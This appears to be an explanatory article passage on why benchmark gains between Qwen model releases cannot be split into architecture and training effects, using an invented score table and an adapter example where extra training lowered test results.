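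Even a fair comparison between Qwen3.6 and Qwen4 would not separate the effects of architecture from those of training, and training alone can change scores a lot. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B kept the architecture of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, yet Alibaba Cloud says it surpassed the older model "by a wide margin" at agentic coding. In Qwen's results, the score rose from 70.0 to 73.4 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real problems in open-source software, and from 60.3 to 67.2 on the multilingual version.

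According to PyTorchKR, Phanthy reports a score of 83.6% on SWE-bench Verified for Phai-A1, its further-trained version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. That is another ten points without any new architectural component. Phanthy has not disclosed its test harness, so some of that gain may come from the test set-up.

To separate the two influences, Qwen would need four models. The scores in this example are invented.

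| | Old training | New training |
|---|---|---|
| Old architecture | 50 | 57 |
| New architecture | 52 | 60 |

Here the new architecture adds two points with the old training and three with the new. But a comparison of two successive releases includes only the 50 and the 60, and the same ten-point gain could come almost entirely from the architecture if the other two scores were different. Measuring the separate effects of sparse attention, the gated residual and the n-gram table would take more models, up to eight for each kind of training to test every combination.

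The Qwen Team has run part of this experiment. For example, it tested the gated residual while holding the training data constant and found an average gain of nearly four points over a single branch. This is good evidence that the component helps a model learn from text. We can't tell from this result how many of the 61.8 points on DeepSWE depend on the component, because an agent's score also reflects later training in using tools, checking its own work and continuing after an error.

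Further training doesn't always help. In an example from merve and Yakefu that 박정환 describes, a small adapter for Qwen4-35B-A3B was trained to sort security alerts. On twelve tasks from a separate cybersecurity test, the original model passed four, the adapter passed six after 50 updates, and a version with 100 updates passed only three, even though the training reward had kept rising slightly. With so few tasks, all three results could be due to chance.
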